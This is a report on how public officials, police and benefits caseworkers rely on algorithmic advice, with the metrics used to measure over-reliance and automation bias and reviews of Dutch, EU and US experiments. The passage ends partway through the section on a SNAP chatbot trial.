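# Human trust, reliance and error in algorithmic decisions by public agencies and courts

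## Trust, reliance and error, and how they are measured

Public agencies and courts increasingly decide cases with the help of software. For example, a welfare office may receive a warning that a claim looks fraudulent, a judge may see a score for a defendant's risk of reoffending, or a clerk may start from a draft written by a language model. A person usually still makes the decision and is often legally expected to catch the system's mistakes. Researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use machines, have methods for testing whether people do catch them. They developed these methods by studying pilots and plant operators, and more recently people who take advice from artificial intelligence (AI).

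Suppose a benefits official is reviewing a claim. The claimant has declared one monthly income, an employer's record shows a higher one, and the system recommends stopping payment. If the record is out of date because the claimant has left that job, the recommendation is wrong, and accepting it takes money from someone entitled to it. If the record is current, the recommendation is right, and rejecting it means paying a benefit the office does not owe. The official could also accept the recommendation without opening the employer's record. If the recommendation happens to be right, no one can detect that lapse from the outcome.

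In this report, *advice* is any score, recommendation, answer or draft that the system gives the person who decides. The *reviewer* is the official, judge or other person who sees the advice and makes the decision. The *decision subject* is the person whose benefit, liberty, debt or other interest is at stake. *Reliance* means acting on the advice, and an *override* is a decision that departs from it. *Over-reliance* is following wrong advice, and *under-reliance* is rejecting right advice. *Appropriate reliance* means telling right advice from wrong, and following or rejecting it accordingly.

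Scoring any of this requires a *ground truth*, an answer to treat as correct. An experimenter usually has one, but a benefits office has to get it from a later audit or an appeal. For some decisions, nobody can supply one.

*Automation bias* is deferring to a system despite contrary information, or without looking for any. The official who never opened the employer's record showed automation bias even if the recommendation was right, so automation bias is not the same as over-reliance. *Selective adherence* is following advice more often when it matches a stereotype about the decision subject. *Human oversight* is an arrangement in which a person monitors a system's output and can change or stop it.

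### From cockpits to case files

Most of this vocabulary comes from aviation and process control. *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) distinguishes the use of automation from its misuse, meaning over-reliance, and its disuse, meaning the neglect of automation that works. A fourth term, abuse, applies when designers and managers automate a task without regard for the effect on the people left in charge of it. In the same decade, the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier studied automation bias in simulated flight tasks. They distinguished errors of omission, where an operator misses a problem because the system gave no warning, from errors of commission, where an operator follows a wrong instruction although other instruments contradict it. *A Framework of Automation Use* (2001), a report by Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues for the US Army Research Laboratory, describes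 both under-use of automated aids and over-reliance on them as common.

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of people relying on automation too much and too little. Pilots who trusted their autopilot did not take manual control even as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them.

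Lee and See used these cases to argue about trust, which they defined as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust in this sense is an attitude, while reliance is a behaviour. In the scheme they took from social psychology, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour, but other factors intervene. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to engage it, or engaging it may take more effort than it saves. Lee and See called the match between trust and a machine's capabilities *calibration*. Overtrust is trust that exceeds those capabilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them.

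People can therefore show either trust or reliance without the other. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank customer who does not trust the adviser but concludes that following the advice is still the best option available. Another customer might trust the adviser in general but decide that this particular suggestion is mistaken. Officials also have reasons to follow advice they doubt. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the European Union's institutions, operators may avoid overriding a recommendation because they fear the consequences if it later proves correct (*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, 2025).

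In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' scores on a trust scale correlated moderately (.425) with their tendency to follow the system's recommendation, accounting for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. Trust may also affect how people check a system's output. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, decided whether to use an AI fact-checker's verdicts and could open the underlying documents with one click. Those who trusted the system more tended to use its explanations, while those who trusted it less tended to rely on the documents. If an agency raises its officials' trust in a tool, they might therefore check the file less, though the association does not show whether trust affects checking or the reverse.

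Behaviour also needs careful interpretation, because people who frequently follow a tool that is frequently right may be doing what they should. The EDPS describes the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision but frequently followed the tool, and the EDPS treats this as a classic case of automation bias. The evidence it gives does not establish bias, which would require knowing how often the tool was wrong and what the officers did, or looked at, in those cases.

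### Counting what reviewers do

Trust is an attitude, so researchers measure it by asking people about it. Schemmer and colleagues used four statements, which participants rated on a seven-point scale from disagreement to agreement. One was "I think I can trust the AI." Another asked whether participants trusted the AI to keep their best interests in mind. A questionnaire written for consumers can be unsuitable in a public office, where the interests at stake belong to the decision subject. Even a well-adapted questionnaire yields one score for the whole system and doesn't measure whether the reviewer noticed the outdated record in the file.

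The simplest behavioural measure is the *acceptance rate*, the share of all advice that reviewers follow, whether or not the advice is correct. AI researchers mostly call it the agreement fraction. Some researchers have used it to measure trust, as Lai and Tan did in an experiment on spotting deceptive hotel reviews. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) re-analyses that experiment.

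An invented example shows what the acceptance rate does not measure. Two reviewers each decide the same 200 files, with advice that is right in 180 and wrong in 20. Each file has only two possible outcomes, such as pay or stop, so a reviewer who overrides wrong advice reaches the right answer.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | System alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides of wrong advice (20 files) | 12 | 3 | 0 |
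| Overrides of right advice (180 files) | 18 | 27 | 0 |
| Acceptance rate | 85% | 85% | 100% |
| Detection rate | 60% | 15% | 0% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 15% | 0% |
| Right decisions | 174 (87%) | 156 (78%) | 180 (90%) |

Both reviewers override the advice in 30 files and accept it in 170, so an audit of acceptance rates alone could not distinguish them. They differ in their *detection rate*, the share of wrong advice that a reviewer overrides, and their *false-alarm rate*, the share of right advice that a reviewer overrides. Reviewer B overrides wrong and right advice at the same rate, and could have done as well by choosing the 30 files at random.

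Reviewer A still accepted wrong advice in eight files. The table cannot show whether A abandoned a correct answer because of the advice or would have made the same mistake without it. Researchers separate these cases with a two-step design taken from studies of human advisers, in which the participant decides, sees the advice, and then decides again. Schemmer and colleagues based two measures on this design.

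Relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice

Relative self-reliance = right first answers kept against wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice

Suppose that reviewer A decided 15 of the 20 wrong-advice files correctly before seeing any advice, and kept 12 of those answers afterwards. Relative self-reliance is then 12 out of 15, or 80%. Suppose also that A first decided 40 of the 180 right-advice files wrongly and corrected 22 of them after seeing the advice. Relative AI reliance is then 22 out of 40, or 55%. A's final answer was wrong in eight of the wrong-advice files. In three of them A gave up a right answer, and in the other five A had independently made the same mistake as the system and stuck to it. The difference doesn't matter to the eight decision subjects, but it matters to the agency,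 because in those five files A needed to know the rules or the facts better, and a warning about automation bias would not have helped.

The same counts give the *switch fraction*, the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the system's answer. Reviewer A initially disagreed with the system in 55 files and switched in 25 of them, or 45%. Like the acceptance rate, the switch fraction does not distinguish between accepting right answers and accepting wrong ones.

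Definitions of over-reliance vary enough to cause confusion. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, defines it as the number of times a reviewer switched from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the advice, divided by the number of times the reviewer's first answer differed from the advice. For reviewer A, that is 3 out of 55, or about 5%. Another researcher might divide the number of times A followed wrong advice by the number of times A received it, which gives 8 out of 20, or 40%, for the same files. A reported rate of over-reliance is therefore hard to interpret without its denominator.

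Where the advice is a number, researchers often use the *weight of advice*:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

An official who first puts an overpayment at 1,000 euros, sees a system's figure of 1,600 and settles on 1,150 has moved a quarter of the way towards the system's figure, so the weight of advice is 150/600, or 0.25. A weight of 0 means the official ignored the advice, and 1 means the official adopted it. (The appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review prints the fraction upside down, which would give 4 here.) The weight of advice measures only influence, so this official scores 0.25 whether the system's figure is right or wrong.

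Schemmer and colleagues tried their two measures in an experiment with 200 participants, one of whom they excluded. Each participant judged 16 hotel reviews as genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI system's verdict. Half the participants also saw an explanation that highlighted the words the verdict was based on. With explanations, relative AI reliance rose from 29.6% to 38.9%, a difference at the usual threshold of statistical significance. Relative self-reliance fell from 71.9% to 69.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Average trust, measured by questionnaire, barely changed, at 4.45 out of 7 without explanations and 4.40 with them.

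The two measures moved in opposite directions in another experiment, reported in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024). Explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that only listed features, meaning participants took more good advice. They also lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation, meaning participants gave up more of their own right answers. A researcher who reported only one measure could have called the explanations a success or a failure, depending on which one.

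The two-step design has two drawbacks. Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance exclude every file in which the first answer and the advice agree, which is 145 of reviewer A's 200 files. The design also changes the task, because most reviewers in public offices see the advice along with the file and do not have to commit to an answer first. Making people commit first is one of the known remedies for over-reliance, called *cognitive forcing*, so an experiment that uses the two-step design may find less over-reliance than the same people would show in their normal work.

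### Sensitivity and the threshold for an override

Detection and false-alarm rates have to be compared together, because one reviewer may catch more errors than another simply by overriding more often. Signal detection theory, which psychologists and statisticians developed in the 1950s, separates the ability to tell two states apart from the willingness to report one of them. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the example of a criminal trial, in which the defendant is guilty or innocent, the evidence is noisy, and the jury needs some threshold for conviction.

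When the theory is applied to advice, each file leaves the reviewer with some degree of suspicion that the advice is wrong. Files with wrong advice arouse more suspicion on average than files with right advice, but the two groups overlap because some wrong advice looks plausible and some right advice looks odd. The reviewer overrides the advice whenever suspicion passes a threshold. *Sensitivity*, or d' ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two groups' average suspicion, measured in standard deviations. The *criterion*, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages.

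d' = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes roughly 1. For reviewer A, z(60%) is 0.25 and z(10%) is −1.28, which gives a d' of about 1.5 and a criterion c of about 0.5. For reviewer B, both rates are 15%, so d' is 0 and c is about 1.0. Both reviewers have a positive c, which means they are reluctant to override.

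The share of right decisions cannot replace these two numbers. Wixted compares two people in a memory test who both have a d' of 2.0, although one gets 84% of answers right and the other 74%. Their memories are equally good, but the second person scores lower because they say yes too readily. Wixted also warns against testing only one of the two states. If all the advice in a test were wrong, a reviewer who overrides everything would score 100%, the same as a reviewer who can tell right advice from wrong. A test of human oversight therefore has to include both right and wrong advice.

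Despite this sensitivity, Reviewer A is right in 87% of files, while the system alone is right in 90%, because A makes 12 good overrides and 18 bad ones. The system's advice is right nine times as often as it is wrong, so overrides increase the number of right decisions only if a reviewer's detection rate is more than nine times their false-alarm rate. A's detection rate is six times A's false-alarm rate.

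A could do better with the same sensitivity and a stricter threshold. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, gives the rule for the best one, which in the terms used here is:

Best threshold = (share of right advice ÷ share of wrong advice) × (stakes when advice is right ÷ stakes when advice is wrong)

The threshold is a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence in the file would be if the advice were wrong than if it were right. The stakes when the advice is right are the value of leaving it alone plus the harm of a false alarm, and the stakes when it is wrong are the value of catching the error plus the harm of missing it. If the two are equal, the best threshold is 9. At that threshold, A would override about 5 of the 20 wrong recommendations and 2 or 3 of the 180 right ones. A's wrong decisions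 would fall from 26 to about 17, making A right in about 91% of files, slightly better than the system. But A would miss 15 of the system's 20 errors, up from eight.

Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which is seldom equal in public decisions. Wrongly stopping a family's only income may do far more harm than paying one month too many. A's threshold is about 2.2, which would be best for someone who weights cases where the advice is wrong about four times as heavily as cases where it is right. Compared with using the system alone, A's overrides do more good than harm if catching an error matters more than 1.5 times as much as avoiding a false alarm. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* similarly scores reliance by payoff instead of by acceptance. An agency that uses such a score has to put the relative weights in writing,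 and choosing them is a policy decision that can't be settled by experiment.

None of this helps reviewer B, whose d' of 0 means that B is as likely to override a correct output as a wrong one. B's most accurate policy is never to override a system that is right nine times in ten. Schemmer and colleagues likewise argue that when errors have no recognisable pattern and nobody can detect them, people should follow whichever of the two, human or machine, does better on average. Human oversight can improve accuracy only where something in the file indicates the error.

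Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied signal detection theory to oversight. They argue that effective oversight requires reliable detection of errors, and that features of the task, the system and the person can each affect sensitivity or the tendency to report an error. They count unfair outputs as errors alongside inaccurate ones. The theory applies easily to inaccuracy, but it applies to unfairness only after someone has chosen a standard of fairness, because that standard determines which outputs a reviewer should have caught. Two auditors using different standards could therefore compute different values of d' for the same reviewer.

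Low sensitivity can result from the information available to reviewers rather than their ability. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, also treats monitoring as signal detection. It first considers whether the cues to an error are accessible, observable and timely, and then whether the person can detect them. If the benefits system does not display the date of the employer's record, d' will be low for everyone in the office. A tool's design can also shift the criterion, meaning how much evidence people demand before they act. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that the usual measures, accuracy and agreement with the AI, do not reveal whether this has happened.

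The formula for d' also assumes normal curves of equal width, and real data often depart from that. It gives no finite value when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, which can easily happen when errors are rare. Wixted describes a standard correction, which for a reviewer who caught none of 20 errors replaces the zero with half an error out of 20, or 2.5%. No correction can make up for having so few errors to measure. Even reviewer A's detection rate of 60%, from 12 errors out of 20, has a 95% confidence interval from about 39% to 78%. It took 200 files to find those 20 errors, and a more accurate system would require more files to find as many.

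### The experimental record

Raees and Papangelis searched for experiments that measured appropriate reliance on AI advice with objective metrics. Their search returned 729 results, and they kept 22 studies, most of them from 2023 to 2025. Twenty used a two-step or multi-step design. Accuracy was the most common metric, used in 16 studies. Thirteen studies measured over-reliance and only eight measured under-reliance.

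The review classified the interventions' effect on appropriate reliance as positive in seven studies, negative in five, and absent or not explicit in six. Cognitive forcing and second opinions were among the methods that helped. Explanations that showed examples or highlighted features made no clear difference overall, and neither did displaying the AI's uncertainty. Harder tasks reduced appropriate reliance.

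Some interventions that reduce over-reliance may help less than they appear to. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), an experimental paper on second opinions, notes that certain interventions, including cognitive forcing, reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. This would happen if people became more willing to override advice without getting better at spotting errors, and a study that measures only over-reliance would count it as an improvement.

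Explanations can produce the opposite shift. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to the advice raised appropriate reliance overall by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The explanations made people somewhat more willing to follow advice, and the effect did not measurably depend on whether the advice was right. The paper cautions against reading the overall gain as evidence that people became better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. These figures give an agency no reason to expect that such explanations would help its staff catch more errors.

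A further reason for caution is that the participants in 20 of the 22 studies were lay people, mostly crowdworkers. The tasks included hotel reviews, bird pictures and mazes. In one study, participants judged the risk that a person would reoffend, as criminal courts do. About half the papers listed lay participants or unfamiliar tasks as a limitation. Raees and Papangelis add that most of the metrics come from tasks with a fixed right answer and a simple choice to accept or reject, and that few researchers have followed the same people over time. The error rates can also be unlike those in an office. Schemmer and colleagues' system was usually right about 86% of the time, but they selected reviews so that its advice was right in exactly half, which gave them enough errors to count. Their participants earned 12 cents for each correct answer and never learned how accurate the system was.

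## Survey experiments with Dutch civil servants

Few of the experiments described so far involved officials. Public administration researchers have recruited them, often for *vignette experiments*, in which each participant reads a short invented case and says what they would decide. The researchers write versions of the case that differ in one feature, such as whether a computer or a person gave the advice, and assign them to participants at random. The groups reading each version should therefore be similar on average, so if their decisions differ by more than chance would produce, that feature is the likely cause.

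Real case files rarely show whether prejudice affects how officials use advice. Officials might follow unfavourable advice more often for claimants from an ethnic minority because of prejudice, or because those claimants also differ from others in income, family size or work history. In a vignette, the researcher can change the claimant's ethnic background and keep every other fact the same.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021), in *Decision-makers Processing of AI Algorithmic Advice*, used this method in three studies in the Netherlands. Participants made decisions about school teachers' employment. They saw a prediction of the teachers' performance and other evidence that contradicted it. Some participants read that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. If people defer to computers in particular, those who read that the prediction came from an algorithm should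 have followed it more often.

In studies 2 and 3, the researchers also varied the ethnic background of the teacher with the low prediction, to test for selective adherence. Selective adherence is related to confirmation bias, the tendency to accept information that fits one's existing beliefs. Someone who expects teachers from a minority to perform badly may accept a low prediction about one of them without much thought, but examine the contrary evidence more closely when the same prediction concerns anyone else. The algorithm's advice would then make a prejudiced decision seem objective.

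| Study | Participants | Did they defer more to the algorithm than to the expert? | Did they follow a low prediction more often for a minority teacher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 605 citizens | No | Not tested |
| 2 | 904 citizens | No | Yes, on a one-sided test |
| 3 | 1,345 civil servants | No | No, less often |

The evidence for selective adherence in study 2 is fairly weak. The difference was significant only on a one-sided test, which has a lower threshold for significance because it covers only differences in the predicted direction. Participants also treated the expert's advice in much the same way, so the difference was not specific to computers. In study 3, the difference was significant in the opposite direction, with civil servants following a low prediction less often when it concerned a teacher from the minority.

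*What influence does AI have on public sector decision-makers?*, VU Amsterdam's short summary of the research, reports that three experiments found selective adherence but omits that the civil servants, the group its title is about, did not show it.

### What a no-advice group would add

Participants responded similarly to the algorithm and the expert, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc interpret as a lack of evidence for automation bias. The result counts against one form of that bias, in which people obey a computer where they would question a person. But it doesn't show that participants resisted the algorithm well, because they may have deferred too much to both sources. The invented figures below give the share of participants who decide against a teacher in two situations.

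| | No advice | Expert's advice | Algorithm's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants ignore all advice | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Participants defer to both sources | 10% | 40% | 40% |

An experiment that compares only the expert and the algorithm would give the same result in both situations. To tell the situations apart, researchers need a *no-advice group*, whose members see the same file without any prediction. In the second situation, the advice raises the share who decide against the teacher by 30 percentage points, although the other evidence in the file contradicts the advice.

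Including a group advised by an expert is still useful, because a study with only an algorithm group and a no-advice group couldn't show whether those 30 points came from a special deference to computers or from a general willingness to take advice. A study with all three groups could answer both questions.

Even then, it would not measure over-reliance, which requires wrong advice. The prediction in the vignette conflicted with other evidence, but the teacher was fictional, so there was no later performance to check it against. A participant who gave the prediction more weight than the other evidence was not necessarily wrong. A researcher who calls that choice automation bias has to argue that the contrary evidence was strong enough to persuade a careful person.

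A difference that is not significant may still exist, so sample size also matters. If half of the 605 people in study 1 saw each source, the margin of error on the difference between the groups could be as much as 8 percentage points either way. For the 1,345 civil servants, it could be about 5 points. A 5-point difference would be hard to detect in an experiment of this size, but it would change 5,000 decisions a year in an agency that makes 100,000 of them.

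Selective adherence is also hard to establish without a no-advice group. Suppose 20% of participants would decide against a majority-group teacher without any advice, and 30% would decide against a minority teacher with an identical file. A low prediction raises both figures by 20 points, to 40% and 50%. That counts as selective adherence, but the prediction was equally persuasive in both cases, and the 10-point gap is discrimination that existed before anyone saw the prediction. If advice strengthened prejudice, the gap would be wider with advice than without it. Study 2 could not distinguish between these two explanations.

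Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, included a group that received no advice. The researchers, mainly from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. The professionals chose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or played a game that involved repaying money. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed, so their decisions had small but real consequences.

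Of these professionals, 460 decided alone. Another 474 had advice from a "fair" AI system that did not use gender or nationality, and 477 had advice from a "generic" system that used both. The generic system strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants did not follow either system closely. Even when a system graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose the better-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. Comparison with the no-advice group shows that the generic system still did harm. Participants who decided alone tended to favour women. With the fair system this tendency disappeared, and with the generic system participants discriminated against women instead. The generic system also moved their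 choices against Italians.

Comparing choices with those of the no-advice group also helped answer the question that study 2 left open. Participants had stated beforehand which kinds of applicant they preferred, and these preferences affected their choices about as much with either system as with none. The advice also affected choices, but it did not strengthen the effect of the preferences. Gaudeul and colleagues also conclude that participants followed the generic system more often when it agreed with their preferences. This is compatible with the first finding because someone who already prefers an applicant will often agree with a system that recommends the same one.

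The EU Policy Lab (2025), a policy unit within the Commission, concluded from this experiment that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The results support this conclusion for the professionals and systems tested. They also show that a low acceptance rate is poor evidence of safety, because advice that people mostly disregard can still change who gets the job. However, none of the participants was recruited as a public official, and officials may work under different rules and incentives.

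### The childcare benefits scandal

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran study 3 shortly after a national scandal over childcare benefits. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination and to biased algorithms, and that this is why the civil servants did not behave like the citizens in study 2.

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and ordered many to repay large sums. It used an algorithm to select applications for officials to check, and applicants without Dutch nationality could receive a higher risk score. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

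These events may plausibly have affected the answers. A civil servant who had just followed the news might well hesitate to act on an unfavourable prediction about someone from a minority, which would explain both the reversal and the missing effect. But study 3 differed from study 2 in at least two ways, since it recruited civil servants instead of citizens and took place in the aftermath of the scandal. Either difference could have changed the result, and there was no earlier sample of civil servants to compare with.

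Civil servants may never have shown selective adherence in this task. Many work under rules on equal treatment and must give reasons for their decisions, which could make them more careful than the general public, regardless of what is in the news.

Alternatively, participants may have recognised what the researchers were testing and given the answer they thought a good official should give. The vignette combined a minority teacher, a doubtful prediction and, for some participants, an algorithm, and they read it soon after a scandal about something very similar. This would also produce a reversal, but the result would be weak evidence of how they handle real files when nobody is studying them.

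The finding in study 2 may also have been due to chance, since it was significant only on a one-sided test. If so, there was no effect for the scandal to remove, but the reversal in study 3 would still need an explanation.

Testing a new sample of citizens at the same time as the civil servants would have helped to choose between these explanations. Citizens had seen the same news, so if their answers had also reversed, the scandal would be a more likely cause. If they had still followed the stereotype, a difference between citizens and officials would be a more likely cause. Comparing officials' responses to the algorithm and to the expert would also help. Officials who had become wary of algorithms should have treated the minority teacher differently mainly when an algorithm made the prediction, whereas officials worried about discrimination in general should have done so with the expert's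 prediction too.

If officials are careful because of a recent scandal, their caution may weaken as memories fade and new staff arrive. An agency has more reason to expect the caution to last if it comes from training or from the rules officials work under.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also see the scandal itself as an example of selective adherence. It shows that a public body can combine an algorithm with human review and still discriminate, but it doesn't establish whether officials deferred to the algorithm more readily when it flagged parents from a minority. That would require records of how often they cleared flagged parents from each group and how often the flags were wrong.

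### Dutch police officers

In *'Just like I thought'*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) tested police officers on a task closer to their own work. The officers read about a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing, and had to help close off the area around each crime. A mock AI system, based on one that the Dutch police were developing, predicted the offenders' escape routes and recommended one of two locations. The officers then chose where to go.

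The researchers had interviewed officers beforehand to learn which location fit their professional judgment. In the robbery, for example, the offenders had fled in a fast car, and officers said that such offenders almost always use the motorway. A recommendation to wait near the motorway was therefore *congruent* with their judgment, and one to wait at the other location was *incongruent*. The system recommended one or the other at random, with or without an explanation. About 400 officers received the survey, and 124 completed at least one case, which gave 294 decisions.

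Officers rated their trust in congruent recommendations at about 5.3 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.9 for incongruent ones, a statistically significant difference. The groups were not perfectly matched, because officers who received unexplained congruent advice reported more trust in technology generally. The researchers considered this mismatch too small to matter much, and noted that the recommendations themselves may have caused it.

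Selten and colleagues conclude that officers "trust and follow" recommendations that match their judgment, but the evidence that officers follow them is indirect. The researchers compared trust in advice that matched officers' judgment (congruent) with trust in advice that did not (incongruent), and then showed that officers who trusted a recommendation more were more likely to follow it. They did not test directly whether officers followed congruent advice more often. Under their statistical model of trust and behaviour, officers would follow about 57% of recommendations at the average trust level for incongruent advice, and about 59% at the average level for congruent advice. The difference in trust therefore accounts for only about two percentage points, though congruence may have had a larger effect in some other way.

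The experiment originally had a no-advice group, which chose between the two locations without a recommendation. The researchers left this group out of the published analysis because they could not use it to test any of their hypotheses about trust. But its choices could show where officers would have gone without advice, and so how many went elsewhere because of the recommendation.

The data also do not establish that the result was confirmation bias. An officer who knows that robbers usually take the motorway has good reason to trust advice that agrees. It becomes a bias when people hold on to a belief despite good evidence against it, and the incongruent recommendations offered little such evidence. Because the crimes were invented, neither location was the right answer, so the experiment cannot support the researchers' further conclusion that officers can correct faulty AI systems. Testing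 that would require some advice to be demonstrably wrong, including some that officers found plausible.

The officers took part in May and early June 2021, a few months after the government resigned over the childcare scandal, and their average trust in the recommendations was still about 5 out of 7. That makes a general suspicion of algorithms among Dutch officials less likely. It doesn't rule out a more specific worry about discrimination, because the police vignettes did not vary anyone's ethnic background.

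One-sentence explanations, such as that robbery suspects often flee by motorway, changed officers' trust very little. Officers found the explained recommendations more detailed, so they had noticed the explanations, but their trust rose by only about 0.13 points (confidence interval −0.13 to 0.40). For incongruent advice, average trust was 4.98 with an explanation and 4.73 without, while for congruent advice it was practically the same either way. The study was too small to establish whether explanations work differently for the two kinds of advice.

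In *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet*, Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer (2025) describe giving people reasons to follow, reject or cross-check a recommendation as a more useful aim for explanations than raising trust. They propose that whether explanations achieve this depends on the person, the task and the organisation. A reason like "suspects often flee by motorway" is of limited use for cross-checking, because it contains no facts about the case that an officer could verify.

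### Strengths and limits of vignettes

Vignettes let researchers present the same case, even a rare or sensitive one, to hundreds of officials without risk to a real decision subject. Few methods are better for testing whether ethnic background alone changes a decision. But the decisions are hypothetical, and several features of real work that affect reliance are missing.

The most important difference between the vignette and office work, for automation bias, may be the search for information. In the teacher vignette, the researchers gave participants the contrary evidence. In an office, that evidence might be in another database or an unread letter, and the official has to decide whether to look for it. Automation bias includes failing to look, so a vignette that supplies all the evidence can miss much of the problem.

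Officials answering a survey also do not have to defend their choice to a manager or face the person affected. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on AI risks, notes that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. Selten and colleagues point out that police officers often work in small teams and under pressure to decide quickly, conditions their survey did not reproduce. These differences could make officials' reliance on the system in practice higher or lower than the survey results suggest.

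Participants in these studies also had no experience with the system, and each made one or a few decisions with it. An official who has seen a system be right several hundred times may stop checking it. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc caution that automation bias could become more common as officials get used to algorithms.

Some of these limits come from the particular designs, not from vignettes in general. Researchers can include advice that is known to be right or wrong, and can compare professionals with the public on the same task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point with 1,592 members of the general public. The cadets followed incorrect advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Both groups failed to follow correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice, and the cadets' training and experience did not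 appear to reduce the first error in the same way. Cadets are not civil servants, but this difference is a reason not to assume that officials will respond to advice as citizens do.

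## Benefits caseworkers and a chatbot of varying accuracy

Questions about benefit rules, such as whether a medical expense counts towards a claim for food assistance, usually have a right answer, unlike the question of whether a fictional teacher should lose their job. Researchers can therefore settle the answers in advance, choose which participants get wrong advice on which questions, and count how often they still answer correctly. A group that gets no advice provides the comparison, so participants don't have to give a first answer before seeing the advice, which the two-step design requires.

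Researchers can also vary how often the advice is wrong. If some participants have a system that is nearly always right and others have one that is wrong almost half the time, the second group should follow the advice less often. If they follow it just as often, they probably can't tell a good system from a bad one. Varying the accuracy also lets an agency look up the results for a tool as accurate as its own.

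Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, used this design with nonprofit caseworkers in Los Angeles who help people apply for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the US programme formerly known as food stamps. The caseworkers advise applicants, while government staff decide who is eligible. Many caseworkers cover a dozen or more programmes, so they can't know the rules of each one in detail.

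### How the trial worked

The researchers took their topics from federal data on the mistakes state agencies make in SNAP cases, such as misapplied deductions. They used a language model to draft questions, which former SNAP auditors then revised, and two auditors confirmed each answer. This produced 770 multiple-choice questions with four or five options each. In one, a client wants to deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. The deduction is valid only if the client is disabled or aged 60 or over.

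The trial used 89 of these questions. Between May and July 2025, 125 caseworkers answered 45 questions each, and the researchers asked them not to use Google, chatbots or other outside help. A randomly chosen 31 caseworkers saw only the questions, while the other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggestion with every question.

The researchers used prepared suggestions instead of a live chatbot. They collected many answers to each question from language models, and experts helped them pick the most helpful right answer and the most plausible wrong one. They had a usable wrong answer for 35 questions. By varying how many of the 45 suggestions were wrong, they created ten levels of accuracy, from 100% (none wrong) down to 53% (21 wrong).

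Caseworkers without chatbot suggestions got 49% of the questions right, compared with the 20 to 25% expected from guessing. Those with suggestions averaged 70%. Chatbots that were 96 to 100% accurate raised caseworkers' accuracy by 27 percentage points, and those that were only 53 to 73% accurate raised it by 8.

### The effect of a single suggestion

Gosciak and colleagues measured the effect of a single suggestion by comparing answers to the 35 questions that had both a right and a wrong suggestion. They sorted the questions by how well the group without suggestions had answered them. The last column of the table is calculated from their results.

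| Questions | No suggestion | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Break-even chatbot accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 35 | 38.0% | 72.9% | 18.5% | 36% |
| Easy (4) | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% | 81% |
| Medium (11) | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% | 56% |
| Hard (20) | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% | 17% |

A wrong suggestion from the chatbot roughly halved the share of correct answers, from 38% to 18.5%. (The paper's text gives the loss as 18 points, but its figures give 19.5.) The drop was largest on easy questions, where three-quarters of caseworkers would have been correct on their own but fewer than a third were correct after a wrong suggestion. Correct suggestions helped most on hard questions, where they tripled the share of correct answers.

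The break-even accuracy is the point at which a chatbot's right suggestions help as much as its wrong ones harm:

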